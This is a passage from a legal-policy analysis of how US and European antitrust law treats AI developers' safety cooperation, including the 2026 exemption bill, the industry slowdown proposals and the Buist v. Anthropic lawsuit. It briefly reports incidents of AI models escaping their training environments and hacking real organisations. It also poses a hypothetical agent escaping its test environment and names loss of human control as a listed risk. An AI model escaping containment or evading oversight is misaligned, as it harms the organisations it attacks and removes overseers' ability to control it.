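| Business review letter | One plan, as its members described it | Usually keeps to it, but can change its mind | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Contracts for joint research, testing or production, and standards bodies; probably not pauses | Must meet the rule of reason | Must meet the rule of reason | Rule of reason; actual damages only, if members gave notice | Rule of reason; actual damages only, if members gave notice |
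| The 2026 AI bill (not yet law) | Sharing information and agreeing on delays to reduce six named risks | Bound if members prove their purpose, but can seek to stop conduct that raises the risks | Bound if members prove their purpose | Bound on the same condition, but only for antitrust laws consistent with federal law | Bound on the same condition |
| Federal legal duty | Whatever the law requires, and nothing beyond it | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound |

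### Sustainability rules abroad

European governments have tried to protect agreements made for a social goal, and in 2021 Austria became the first to write an exemption into its competition statute. Competitors normally have to show that consumers get a fair share of an agreement's benefits. Austrian law now presumes this if the benefits contribute substantially to an ecologically sustainable or climate-neutral economy. The exemption seems to have been used little, and no Austrian court is known to have upheld an agreement under it. One likely reason is that an agreement affecting trade between EU member states must also satisfy EU law, which Austria cannot change. Similarly, an American state cannot excuse a violation of the Sherman Act.

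The European Commission added a chapter on sustainability to its guidelines on agreements between competitors in June 2023. The chapter describes what ICLE calls a "soft safe harbor" for sustainability standards. To qualify, a standard must meet conditions such as being voluntary, being open to all and leaving firms free to exceed it. It must also either avoid a significant rise in prices or cover firms that together hold no more than 20% of the market. The Commission published its first guidance letter on a sustainability agreement only in July 2025, when it cleared a plan by container terminals to buy battery-electric equipment together.

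Britain's Competition and Markets Authority issued its Green Agreements Guidance in October 2023. The guidance is most lenient toward agreements that combat climate change, for which the authority counts the benefits to all British consumers, not only those who buy the product. The authority also invited companies to bring it their plans and said it would not fine those that followed its advice. It published opinions on two proposals within about six months, but has published few since. The Fairtrade Foundation had proposed that retailers commit to buying more Fairtrade goods, and the conservation group WWF that supermarkets press their suppliers for emissions targets.

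The Dutch authority has been the most active, giving favourable informal opinions on at least four plans by the end of 2022. These included a plan by Shell and TotalEnergies to store carbon dioxide under the North Sea and one by soft drink makers to stop putting plastic handles on their multipacks.

In a case very like the coal dispute, the Dutch authority also objected to a 2013 plan by power companies, environmental groups and the government to close five old coal-fired plants under a national energy agreement. It estimated that the closures would cost electricity users about €75 million a year and bring about €30 million a year in benefits, mainly from cleaner air. It counted no benefit from lower carbon dioxide emissions, because the EU caps total emissions and other companies could have used the permits the plants no longer needed. Although the companies could not lawfully agree to produce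 less, the state could order it, and the government then set efficiency standards that the old plants could not meet. All five had closed by 2017.

None of the favourable opinions described here let competitors sell less of their main product. There may be few opinions because the guidance is clear enough for companies to proceed without asking, or because companies have few such agreements to propose. The guidance binds only the authorities that wrote it. A British customer who thinks an agreement raised prices can still sue, and the court can disagree with the guidance.

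HSBC and Barclays left the banking alliance nearly two years after the British guidance appeared. The guidance could not have protected their American business, because a British promise not to fine a bank does not bind the Texas attorney general. A company that operates worldwide has to plan for the strictest country in which it can be sued. Most major AI developers are American, so more lenient law in Europe would help them even less than it helped the banks.

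### The agencies' 2026 inquiry

On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should replace the withdrawn guidelines. The FTC said new kinds of alliances and joint ventures had led to more requests for clarity. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the withdrawal in 2024, so companies had some reason to hope for a replacement.

Several submissions asked the agencies to address AI safety. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, wrote specifically to request guidance on AI safety and security work. RAND and the Council on Strategic Risks also asked for guidance, according to Just Security. The requests therefore came both from groups worried about catastrophe and from one that usually wants less regulation.

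Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, makes the fullest economic argument for protecting safety collaboration, in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He argues that common testing methods, incident reports and safety baselines usually help competition, because buyers can trust the products more and new firms know what standards they have to meet. He would protect such work unless the companies use safety as a pretext for a cartel or for excluding rivals. He would not protect "naked agreements" on output, which serve no productive joint project. Even his proposal would probably not cover an agreement simply to stop training larger models.

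The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, when several antitrust experts told the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) that they most wanted the safe harbours back. One explained that clear numbers make it easier to advise clients. By early August the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

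### Exemption or guidance

Felstead thinks that most safety work, such as joint testing and incident reports, would survive an antitrust lawsuit. He worries that cautious company lawyers will forbid it anyway, because a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. To make the legal protection clearer, he recommends in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) amending the research statute, creating an exemption modelled on the cybersecurity one, and restoring the guidelines with explicit protection for safety research.

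The best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation concerns distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's more capable one. American developers accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He told Congress that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. All the members lose money when someone copies their models, so fear of liability is the most natural explanation for their reluctance to cooperate.

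Other evidence is weaker. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests that antitrust fears may have been the reason. ICLE's submission cites his article as an illustration of the problem, so the two sources amount to a single conjecture. Developers also have commercial reasons to hide an unreleased model from a rival. The Just Security article calls antitrust a central factor but says that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. Its two authors helped to develop the legislation they recommend.

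Most of the antitrust specialists consulted in November 2026 for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption for rivals who agree to slow the release of new capabilities. The panel included former senior enforcers, and its most common answer was that agency guidance would help but Congress should not intervene. One member recalled a "long history" of industries that had used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of the developers. Only one was clearly willing to consider an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, agrees that existing law leaves developers more room than the debate suggests.

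One panel member objected that if the agencies accept that safety can outweigh a loss of competition, they will have to weigh other social goals too, which National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978) arguably forbids. The member still preferred guidance to a statute, because agencies can correct guidance more easily when the technology changes.

This preference for guidance makes sense for joint testing, which is probably already lawful, but guidance works poorly for a joint delay. If the engineers' case prevents courts from counting safety as a benefit, agency guidance cannot change that, and thirteen states could still sue companies that relied on the guidance. Agencies can also revise guidance easily, which makes it a weak basis for a commitment that has to outlast an election.

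The harshest critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Ferguson has also questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreed slowdown could save the leading developers billions of dollars in computing costs and protect their lead over newcomers. If they only wanted a slower pace, they could ask Congress for a legal duty to slow down that would bind both them and their rivals.

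But a company can profit from a slowdown and still be right that one is needed, and Congress may take years to impose a duty. An exemption would also test the companies' sincerity. In a statement published by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI argues that developers who can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". If they got the exemption and still shared nothing, antitrust law would not have been the main obstacle. The charge that an exemption is a ruse is much stronger against a general waiver than against a bill that requires companies to name the danger in advance and prove their purpose later.

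### Naming the harm

How well an exemption works depends heavily on how Congress defines its purpose. The European guidelines use "sustainability" to cover climate change, human rights, workers' incomes and animal welfare, among other things. "Safety" can be read just as broadly, to mean preventing a pandemic but also protecting children from harmful advice, limiting political misinformation or saving jobs.

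A law that protected any agreement made for "AI safety" would invite abuse because the term is so broad. The three largest developers could agree not to release cheap models that users can modify freely, on the ground that such models are hard to control. That is a serious safety argument, but the agreement would also remove the developers' cheapest competition. A judge would have to decide which reason mattered more, with little guidance from the statute.

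A broad exemption for "safety" would also be easier to reverse. Opponents of the climate alliances attacked "ESG" and "woke investments", terms broad enough to include whatever their voters disliked most, so they did not need to argue against preventing floods or heatwaves. They could attack a "safety" exemption the same way once developers used it to limit what a chatbot may say about an election. An exemption limited to dangers such as models that help terrorists make smallpox would be much harder to campaign against.

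The drafts of the AI exemption became more specific over time. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a nonprofit group, proposed to protect sharing about any "frontier model risk". The bill of July 2026 lists six risks instead:

- a hostile country stealing or copying AI, or using it as a weapon;
- help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons;
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
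- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, control or shut down an AI system;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers;
- vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of them or benefits a hostile country.

The bill also lists the acts it permits. Companies that share information may not use the exemption to fix prices, divide up markets, boycott anyone or exchange data on prices and costs. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign attacks, a cause both parties already support. AIP's bill tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors in the House, but that support had not been enough to pass the bill. Gold's *Senators sought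 to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026.

Suppose four developers find that their next models can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. They notify the Justice Department and agree to withhold the models for 60 days while they fix the problem. The bill's text would expressly protect this agreement, so an attorney general who sued would have to argue that the danger was invented or the delay too broad. The bill would not protect the same four developers if they agreed to slow down because AI was destroying jobs too quickly, even if their concern was sincere.

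A list can miss a danger that nobody foresaw, and Congress may be slow to add it. Some of the bill's items are also broad. The bill covers the "potential" for harm without saying how likely the harm must be, and almost any model that writes excellent software could help someone build a cyber weapon. Developers could stretch the cyber weapon item to justify delaying nearly everything. The required notice limits this problem a little, because companies must commit to a specific risk before the delay begins and cannot look for a better one after someone sues.

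## The AI slowdown proposals of 2026 and the first lawsuit

Between June and September 2026, without waiting for Congress, leaders of several AI companies argued publicly that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. On September 18, four of their customers filed *Buist v. Anthropic*, the first antitrust suit over an AI slowdown. The case depends on whether a public discussion among rivals had already become an agreement.

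### A pause with conditions

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to human survival, asked all AI developers to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no developer paused. Felstead explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that none could be confident the others would follow.

Anthropic addressed that problem on June 4, 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. In it, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark considered what might happen if AI systems began to design their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", meaning work on the most capable models. Favaro and Clark wrote that if developers could check on one another, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause",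 as long as others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner."

A coordinated pause would require several well-funded developers in several countries to stop on the same terms, each with proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark admitted that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead. One company could pause alone immediately, but they thought this would mostly change who was in front.

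An offer to stop if others stop, with inspections, is ordinary in arms control, but cement makers who exchanged the same offer about their kilns would be describing a cartel, with inspections to keep members from cheating. Felstead similarly warned on June 29 that the features that would make a pause work would also prove that an agreement existed. He expected developers' lawyers to worry about treble damages and class actions, and the first class action was filed less than three months later.

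On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other developers asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown becomes necessary. Nolan reported on their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The count later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), who names OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

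The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma in the title is a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each participant does better by defecting, whatever the others do. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, backed the employees on August 4. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), published by his office, he cited recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations, and he asked for mandatory rules.

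The employees' statement was the legally safest of the summer's proposals, because the *Noerr* doctrine protects competitors who ask the government to act. A plaintiff may still be able to use the statement as evidence. In *Pennington*, the Supreme Court noted that a judge may let a jury hear about lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct, even though nobody can be liable for the lobbying itself.

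### Four days in September

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay that led to the lawsuit. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote. He promised that progress would "still seem fast" and said that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up.

Amodei evidently used "we" to mean more than Anthropic, because he called for cooperation across the industry and saw that antitrust law might be an obstacle. The distinction matters because any company may announce that it will improve its own products more slowly, but a proposal for the leading developers to slow down together invites competitors to hold back what they sell. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated "or at least" enabled talks among developers. Officials would not have to take part, but they would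 need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

In that passage, Amodei asked for permission to talk, but press reports soon described the request as permission to coordinate a slower pace, which is much broader. A waiver for conversations would let two developers compare how they test models for dangerous skills, but it would not obviously let them agree to train smaller models. Even a narrow waiver from a federal agency would not have stopped the subscribers from suing.

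Huamani reports that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day. On September 14, Altman welcomed the idea of a "federal framework that sets consistent safety requirements", but added that OpenAI saw no need to wait for Congress to pass a law or an antitrust exemption before it started providing "this confidence".

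On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). This may be the most important statement of the four days, because it concerned private contact among rivals. Designing tests for biological weapons risks together would be ordinary safety work, but discussing when to release their next models would create a serious antitrust problem.

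### What the subscribers allege

The four plaintiffs, who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying subscribers and are asking for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

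The plaintiffs claim that the four companies violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the rate at which they improve competing products. They argue that the agreement would harm quality, because subscribers would keep paying for models that improve less than they would have under competition. Antitrust law recognises this kind of harm. For example, if two airlines agreed never to add legroom, their passengers would be worse off even if fares stayed the same.

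The subscribers have two advantages over the states in the coal suit. The AI companies would be restraining their own output, which makes the per se rule a bigger threat to them than it was to the asset managers. The subscribers also bought directly from the companies they are suing, so they avoid most of the trouble that *Illinois Brick* causes for claims based on household electricity bills.

If the judge applied the rule of reason, the subscribers would have to define a market in which the companies have power. The defendants could point to many other chatbots, including models that anyone can download and run. The subscribers would do better with a market limited to the most capable models, and they could use the developers' own proposals to help define it. Favaro and Clark wrote about developers "at or near the frontier" because a pause without them would accomplish little.

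The subscribers' evidence of an agreement consists almost entirely of public statements and press reports. They argue that the deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes.

The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema chain had written to eight film distributors, asking them to require higher ticket prices at rival cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients, so every distributor knew the others had received the same request. The distributors largely complied. The Court held that they had conspired, even if they never discussed the plan with one another, because they knew the chain wanted joint action and took part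 in it. Everyone in the AI industry could likewise read Amodei's essay and see whom it concerned.

However, the distributors had also changed their contracts, which gave the Court conduct to examine. The AI executives had mainly posted messages of support. Agreeing with a rival about a danger does not commit anyone to a release schedule, and nobody has identified a public statement in September that set the size or start date of the slowdown.

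Judge Kernodle's ruling does not bind a court in California, but both sides could use it. The AI companies could argue that their executives' posts, like the asset managers' pledges, were addressed to the public and not to one another. The subscribers could answer that the judge still accepted similar statements and a shared moral cause as circumstantial evidence. The AI executives answered within a day, and three of their companies had been working together privately, which is better evidence of contact than the judge had in the coal case.

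The subscribers also use Amodei's request for a waiver against him. They point out that Congress has passed no exemption and no agency has required a slowdown. They argue that the request shows the companies understood they were coordinating, and that Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait shows they meant to go ahead anyway.

The argument about the waiver is fairly weak. A company may ask for legal clearance because it thinks a plan is illegal, or because it thinks the plan is legal and wants to avoid paying lawyers to prove it. If courts treated every such request as an admission, careful companies would stop asking. The request does help the subscribers somewhat, because it suggests that Amodei had joint action in mind and not four separate decisions. Altman's reply is harder to interpret. He said the work of providing "this confidence" could start without an exemption, and that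 work could mean safety testing, a slowdown or both.

The subscribers do not claim that the companies invented the danger. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, ask Congress for rules or seek an exemption. They object to the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the most powerful technology companies control its safety.

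Both sides therefore say that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about who may decide to slow it down. The law clearly lets one company slow down alone, which the developers consider nearly useless. Rowley's clients want companies to remain individually accountable, but accountability will not make a developer slow down for long if it loses its customers by doing so. The subscribers have a better argument about legitimacy, which is that four executives should not decide how quickly everyone else gets a technology when voters can elect people to decide.

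### How the companies could defend themselves

None of the four companies immediately commented on the suit, so their defences can only be predicted. No ruling had appeared by early December 2026, eleven weeks after the filing, so the claims remain untested in court. Still, the filing shows that an executive's public call for joint restraint can bring a nationwide class action within six days, before the companies have signed anything.

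The companies might first try to avoid the antitrust question. If a subscription contract requires customers to settle disputes individually through private arbitration, the company can ask the judge to enforce that requirement. If the judge agreed, the companies would face individual claims from four people with $20 subscriptions, a much smaller threat than a nationwide class action.

If that fails, the companies' most promising defence is that they made no agreement. Under *Twombly*, the subscribers must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, and four executives who read the same research could each have concluded on their own that the industry was moving too fast. Anthropic's June proposal also depended on a verification system that did not yet exist. The subscribers would reply that Lehane's statement entitles them to find out what the companies discussed, and a judge would probably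 find the question hard to decide.

The companies could also argue that no slowdown has happened. This would be a limited defense, because Section 1 forbids the agreement itself, whether or not anyone carries it out. Private plaintiffs must show an actual injury to collect damages, but only a threatened injury to get an injunction. The subscribers could therefore lose their claim for damages and still ask the judge to forbid future coordination.

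Later events have complicated this defence. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic on November 30. If Anthropic decided on the delay on its own, it did what the subscribers say it is allowed to do. Their lawyers will still want to know whether anyone at OpenAI or Google heard about it beforehand.

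The subscribers' damages claim is probably the weakest part of the case. If 10 million people pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5% less to them than it would otherwise have been, they lose a total of $10 million a month, or $360 million over a year after trebling. In the six days between the essay and the complaint, they would have lost only about $2 million before trebling, even assuming the slowdown affected their chatbots immediately. To prove the 5%, an expert would have to describe models that nobody built and estimate how much more subscribers would have valued them.

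### Washington's response

On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson gave the first public sign of the Trump administration's view. He said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He argued that regulation would shield established companies from new competitors, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the two requests together. Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

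His concern is reasonable. A safety rule that costs every developer $100 million a year would put most start-ups out of business but be a minor burden for a company with billions in revenue. An exemption could then let the surviving companies agree on how hard to compete. But a developer that sincerely wanted a slowdown might also ask for both a legal duty and an exemption, since either would solve its antitrust problem and it could not know which one Congress would pass.

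President Trump also objected, but he thought regulation might ruin the leading developers, whereas Ferguson feared it would protect them. Trump called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", Huamani reports. On September 19 he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but he gave few details.

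AI companies also took their case to Congress and federal regulators. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established company from competitors. Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow waiver, so either the companies' request had broadened or the two sides were describing it differently.

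Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an antitrust exemption. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition. Most Republicans have followed Trump's position, but Republican Senator Jim Banks is a sponsor of the exemption bill introduced in July.

These remarks suggest that developers are unlikely to get an exemption soon. They are much weaker evidence of what the enforcement agencies will do, because nobody quoted here announced an investigation or called the September exchange illegal. The FTC could still act against the companies without joining the subscribers' suit, because it can challenge an invitation to collude even if no competitor accepts it. In 2006, for example, it obtained a settlement from Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, after its chief executive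 used an investor call to propose ending a price war with the company's only rival. A private plaintiff could not have brought that case, because the law the FTC used does not let private parties sue.

### Waiting periods and capability limits

Anthropic and OpenAI each published another proposal on November 30, despite the lawsuit and the hostile reception in Washington. Anthropic's included a step the company could take alone, while OpenAI's depended on an agreement among developers.

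In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary measures that Anthropic was taking towards them. One measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and a first small step towards a speed limit.

The waiting period carries little antitrust risk if Anthropic really adopted it alone, but it may also do little for safety. If Anthropic finished such a model every 90 days, the restriction would apply about 16% of the time, and its researchers could presumably keep working with the previous model. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop,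 and that Amodei is offering to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. A longer wait would do more for safety, but Anthropic would also lose more ground to rivals that did not wait. The shortness of the wait is therefore some evidence for the developers' claim that they cannot slow down much alone.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

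Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Developers could agree that no developer will train a model below a certain perplexity until it has shown that its safeguards work.

On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. That method could make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without making it better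 at predicting text.

This disagreement helps the companies in court. If Anthropic and OpenAI were still arguing in December about how to measure capability, they are very unlikely to have agreed on a precise limit in September. The subscribers could answer that they allege a general understanding to slow down, and that companies can agree on a goal before working out the details.

A common limit would carry more antitrust risk than anything the executives said in September. Under OpenAI's proposal, competitors would agree on how capable their products may become, whereas each bank in the Net-Zero Banking Alliance chose its own targets. The developers would also need to exchange figures to enforce the limit. Publishing the perplexity of a finished model reveals about as much as publishing last year's emissions, but rivals would learn from a planned model's figure how hard they have to compete.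 The states make the same claim about coal producers' emissions targets. If the developers ever agree on a measure and a number, the subscribers will have the definite terms that the September statements lack.

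## How the comparison fares for four kinds of AI safety agreement

The climate alliances are an imperfect guide to how antitrust law would treat a safety agreement among AI developers. The developers would be more exposed than the banks and asset managers were in some respects and less exposed in others. Much also depends on what they agree to do.

### How AI developers differ from banks and asset managers

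The most important difference is that AI developers sell the product they would hold back. BlackRock and State Street own shares in coal companies but do not mine coal, which is why Judge Kernodle declined to apply the per se rule to them. State Street also objected that the states were advancing "a new and dangerous antitrust theory", as ESG Today reports, but a suit against four developers who agreed to delay their own models could rely on existing antitrust theory.

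An AI pause would also be explicit. In the coal case, the states have to infer an output limit from votes and pledges about other things. A pause would need precise terms, because each developer would have to know what to stop, when to stop it and how to check on the others. A plaintiff could attach the written agreement to the complaint. Precise terms would help the developers in one way, because a judge could see if the pause covered only one kind of model for 60 days.

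Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, whereas more than 700 investors belonged to Climate Action 100+. A group that small could negotiate a detailed agreement and notice cheating much more easily, which makes a pause more practical. For the same reasons, a court would more readily believe that the companies had a secret understanding. Any damages would also be split among fewer members.

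A small group is also more vulnerable to members leaving. Climate Action 100+ carried on after JPMorgan and State Street left, because a pension fund can press an oil company without their help. A pause among four developers would probably end if one of them resumed training, since the others would fall further behind the longer they waited. An exit would do much less damage to a group that only shares safety reports, because the remaining three companies could still learn from one another.

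Customers' losses would be much harder to calculate for AI than for coal, which protects developers from damages but not from an injunction. Coal has a price per ton, so an economist can at least start from how much it rose. If developers paused, a subscription might still cost $20, and customers would lose only the improvements they never received. The headline of Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) describes the alleged injury as a reduced "value of subscriptions".

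AI developers are also in a better political position than the climate alliances, though a less settled one. All 13 attorneys general in the coal suit were Republicans when they settled with Vanguard, according to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*. The parties are less neatly divided over the danger from AI. A Democrat and a Republican in each chamber introduced the exemption bill, while the companies' critics include both President Trump's FTC chair and Hanley and Rao, who wrote in the left-leaning *Washington Monthly*. Neither party, then, is determined to break up the developers' agreements or committed to defending them.

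Party control of state enforcement can also change. A Democrat, Nathan Johnson, won the November 2026 race for Texas attorney general, according to Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*. The office that led the coal suit will therefore change parties. Johnson could try to withdraw Texas from the case, but the other 12 states could continue without it.

Foreign competitors would help developers' defense under the rule of reason, because customers who can switch to a Chinese model are harder to exploit, but not under the per se rule, which ignores market power. They would also make a pause harder to defend politically. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning about a slowdown that "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". The climate alliances had a milder version of this problem. Private mines in Wyoming could dig the coal that listed companies left in the ground,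 but that did not raise national security concerns.

### Four agreements, from sharing to stopping

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI & Antitrust: Reconciling Tensions Between Competition Law and Cooperative AI Development* (2021) assessed the legal risk of 14 kinds of AI cooperation under European Union law, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. They ranged from ordinary practices, such as exchanging information and setting standards, to plans for a more distant future, such as the "windfall clause", a promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. Hua and Belfield thought well-structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns. They were writing well before any developer proposed a pause, and before ChatGPT existed, when few people paid for AI models and so few could claim to have lost anything.

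They also considered a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. Felstead explains that OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own. But the rival would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and the charter says the details would be worked out in "case-by-case agreements". Section 1 would apply once the two companies made such an agreement.

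The table below puts four arrangements through the same questions under American law, assuming that Congress passes no new exemption.

| Arrangement | Is there an agreement? | Does it limit output? | Likely rule | Who has a realistic claim? | What do public moral statements add? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident and test results | Yes, to share | No, unless the results reveal commercial plans | Rule of reason | Agencies and states; customers if they can show a loss | Very little |
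| A common evaluation standard | Yes, on a method | Only if members promise not to release models that fail | Rule of reason, if the standard sets no release limit | The same, plus developers the standard shuts out | Some evidence of purpose |
| Separate contracts with one auditor | Disputed | Yes, whenever a result triggers a pause | Uncertain | Agencies, states and customers | Evidence that the contracts are linked |
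| A joint pause or capability cap | Yes | Yes | Probably per se | Agencies, states and customers | Little, because the agreement is plain |

### Sharing incidents and test results

Developers already share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that few details are public.

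If an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment through a flaw in widely used software, OpenAI could tell Google what the flaw was and how to fix it without mentioning the price or release date of its next model. When the federal agencies approved the sharing of cyber threat information in 2014, they explained that such information is technical and very different from prices or business plans. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues that this is also true of AI.

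AI test results, however, can reveal more than a software flaw does. If Google learned in April that an unreleased OpenAI model had become dangerously good at cyberattacks, it would also learn that the model was good at programming and perhaps close to release. Felstead warned in Lawfare in March 2026 that work on pre-release models "may face greater antitrust uncertainty". An independent body could reduce this risk by collecting the reports and passing on only what other developers need to protect themselves. *Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article about self-regulation, similarly recommends "carefully bounded information sharing".

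Joint safety research has a good economic justification too. The Mercatus Center told the agencies in 2026 that companies usually cannot capture the full value of a basic discovery because others also benefit from it. A company working alone may therefore spend too little on, say, a method for detecting when a model is lying. A subscriber would struggle to show that sharing such a method made the service worse.

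### A common evaluation standard

In *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, O'Keefe (2021) highlights the Supreme Court's observation in *Allied Tube* that companies adopting a common standard are in effect agreeing not to make, sell or buy products that fall short of it. This describes some AI standards better than others. If developers agree only on how to test whether a model can help make a pathogen, a developer whose model scores high can still publish the result and release the model. If they also promise not to release any model above a certain score, they have agreed to limit output.

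A standard can also harm small competitors. If the test cost $5 million per model, a large developer could easily pay, but a start-up might have to close. ICLE wants the agencies to confirm that they will ordinarily judge safety standards under the rule of reason if the standards are open and nondiscriminatory. Developers could make a stronger case that their standard meets that condition by publishing the test and letting outsiders run it cheaply.

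Brookings doubts that a voluntary code would be enough, because nobody would enforce it and it would be only as good as its least careful member. It points to industry bodies that write rules for stockbrokers and power companies under federal supervision. Developers could not copy that arrangement on their own, because Congress gave the supervisors their authority. If developers enforced a code without supervision, for example by refusing to supply a company that failed the test, they would risk a boycott claim.

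### O'Keefe's code for AI engineers

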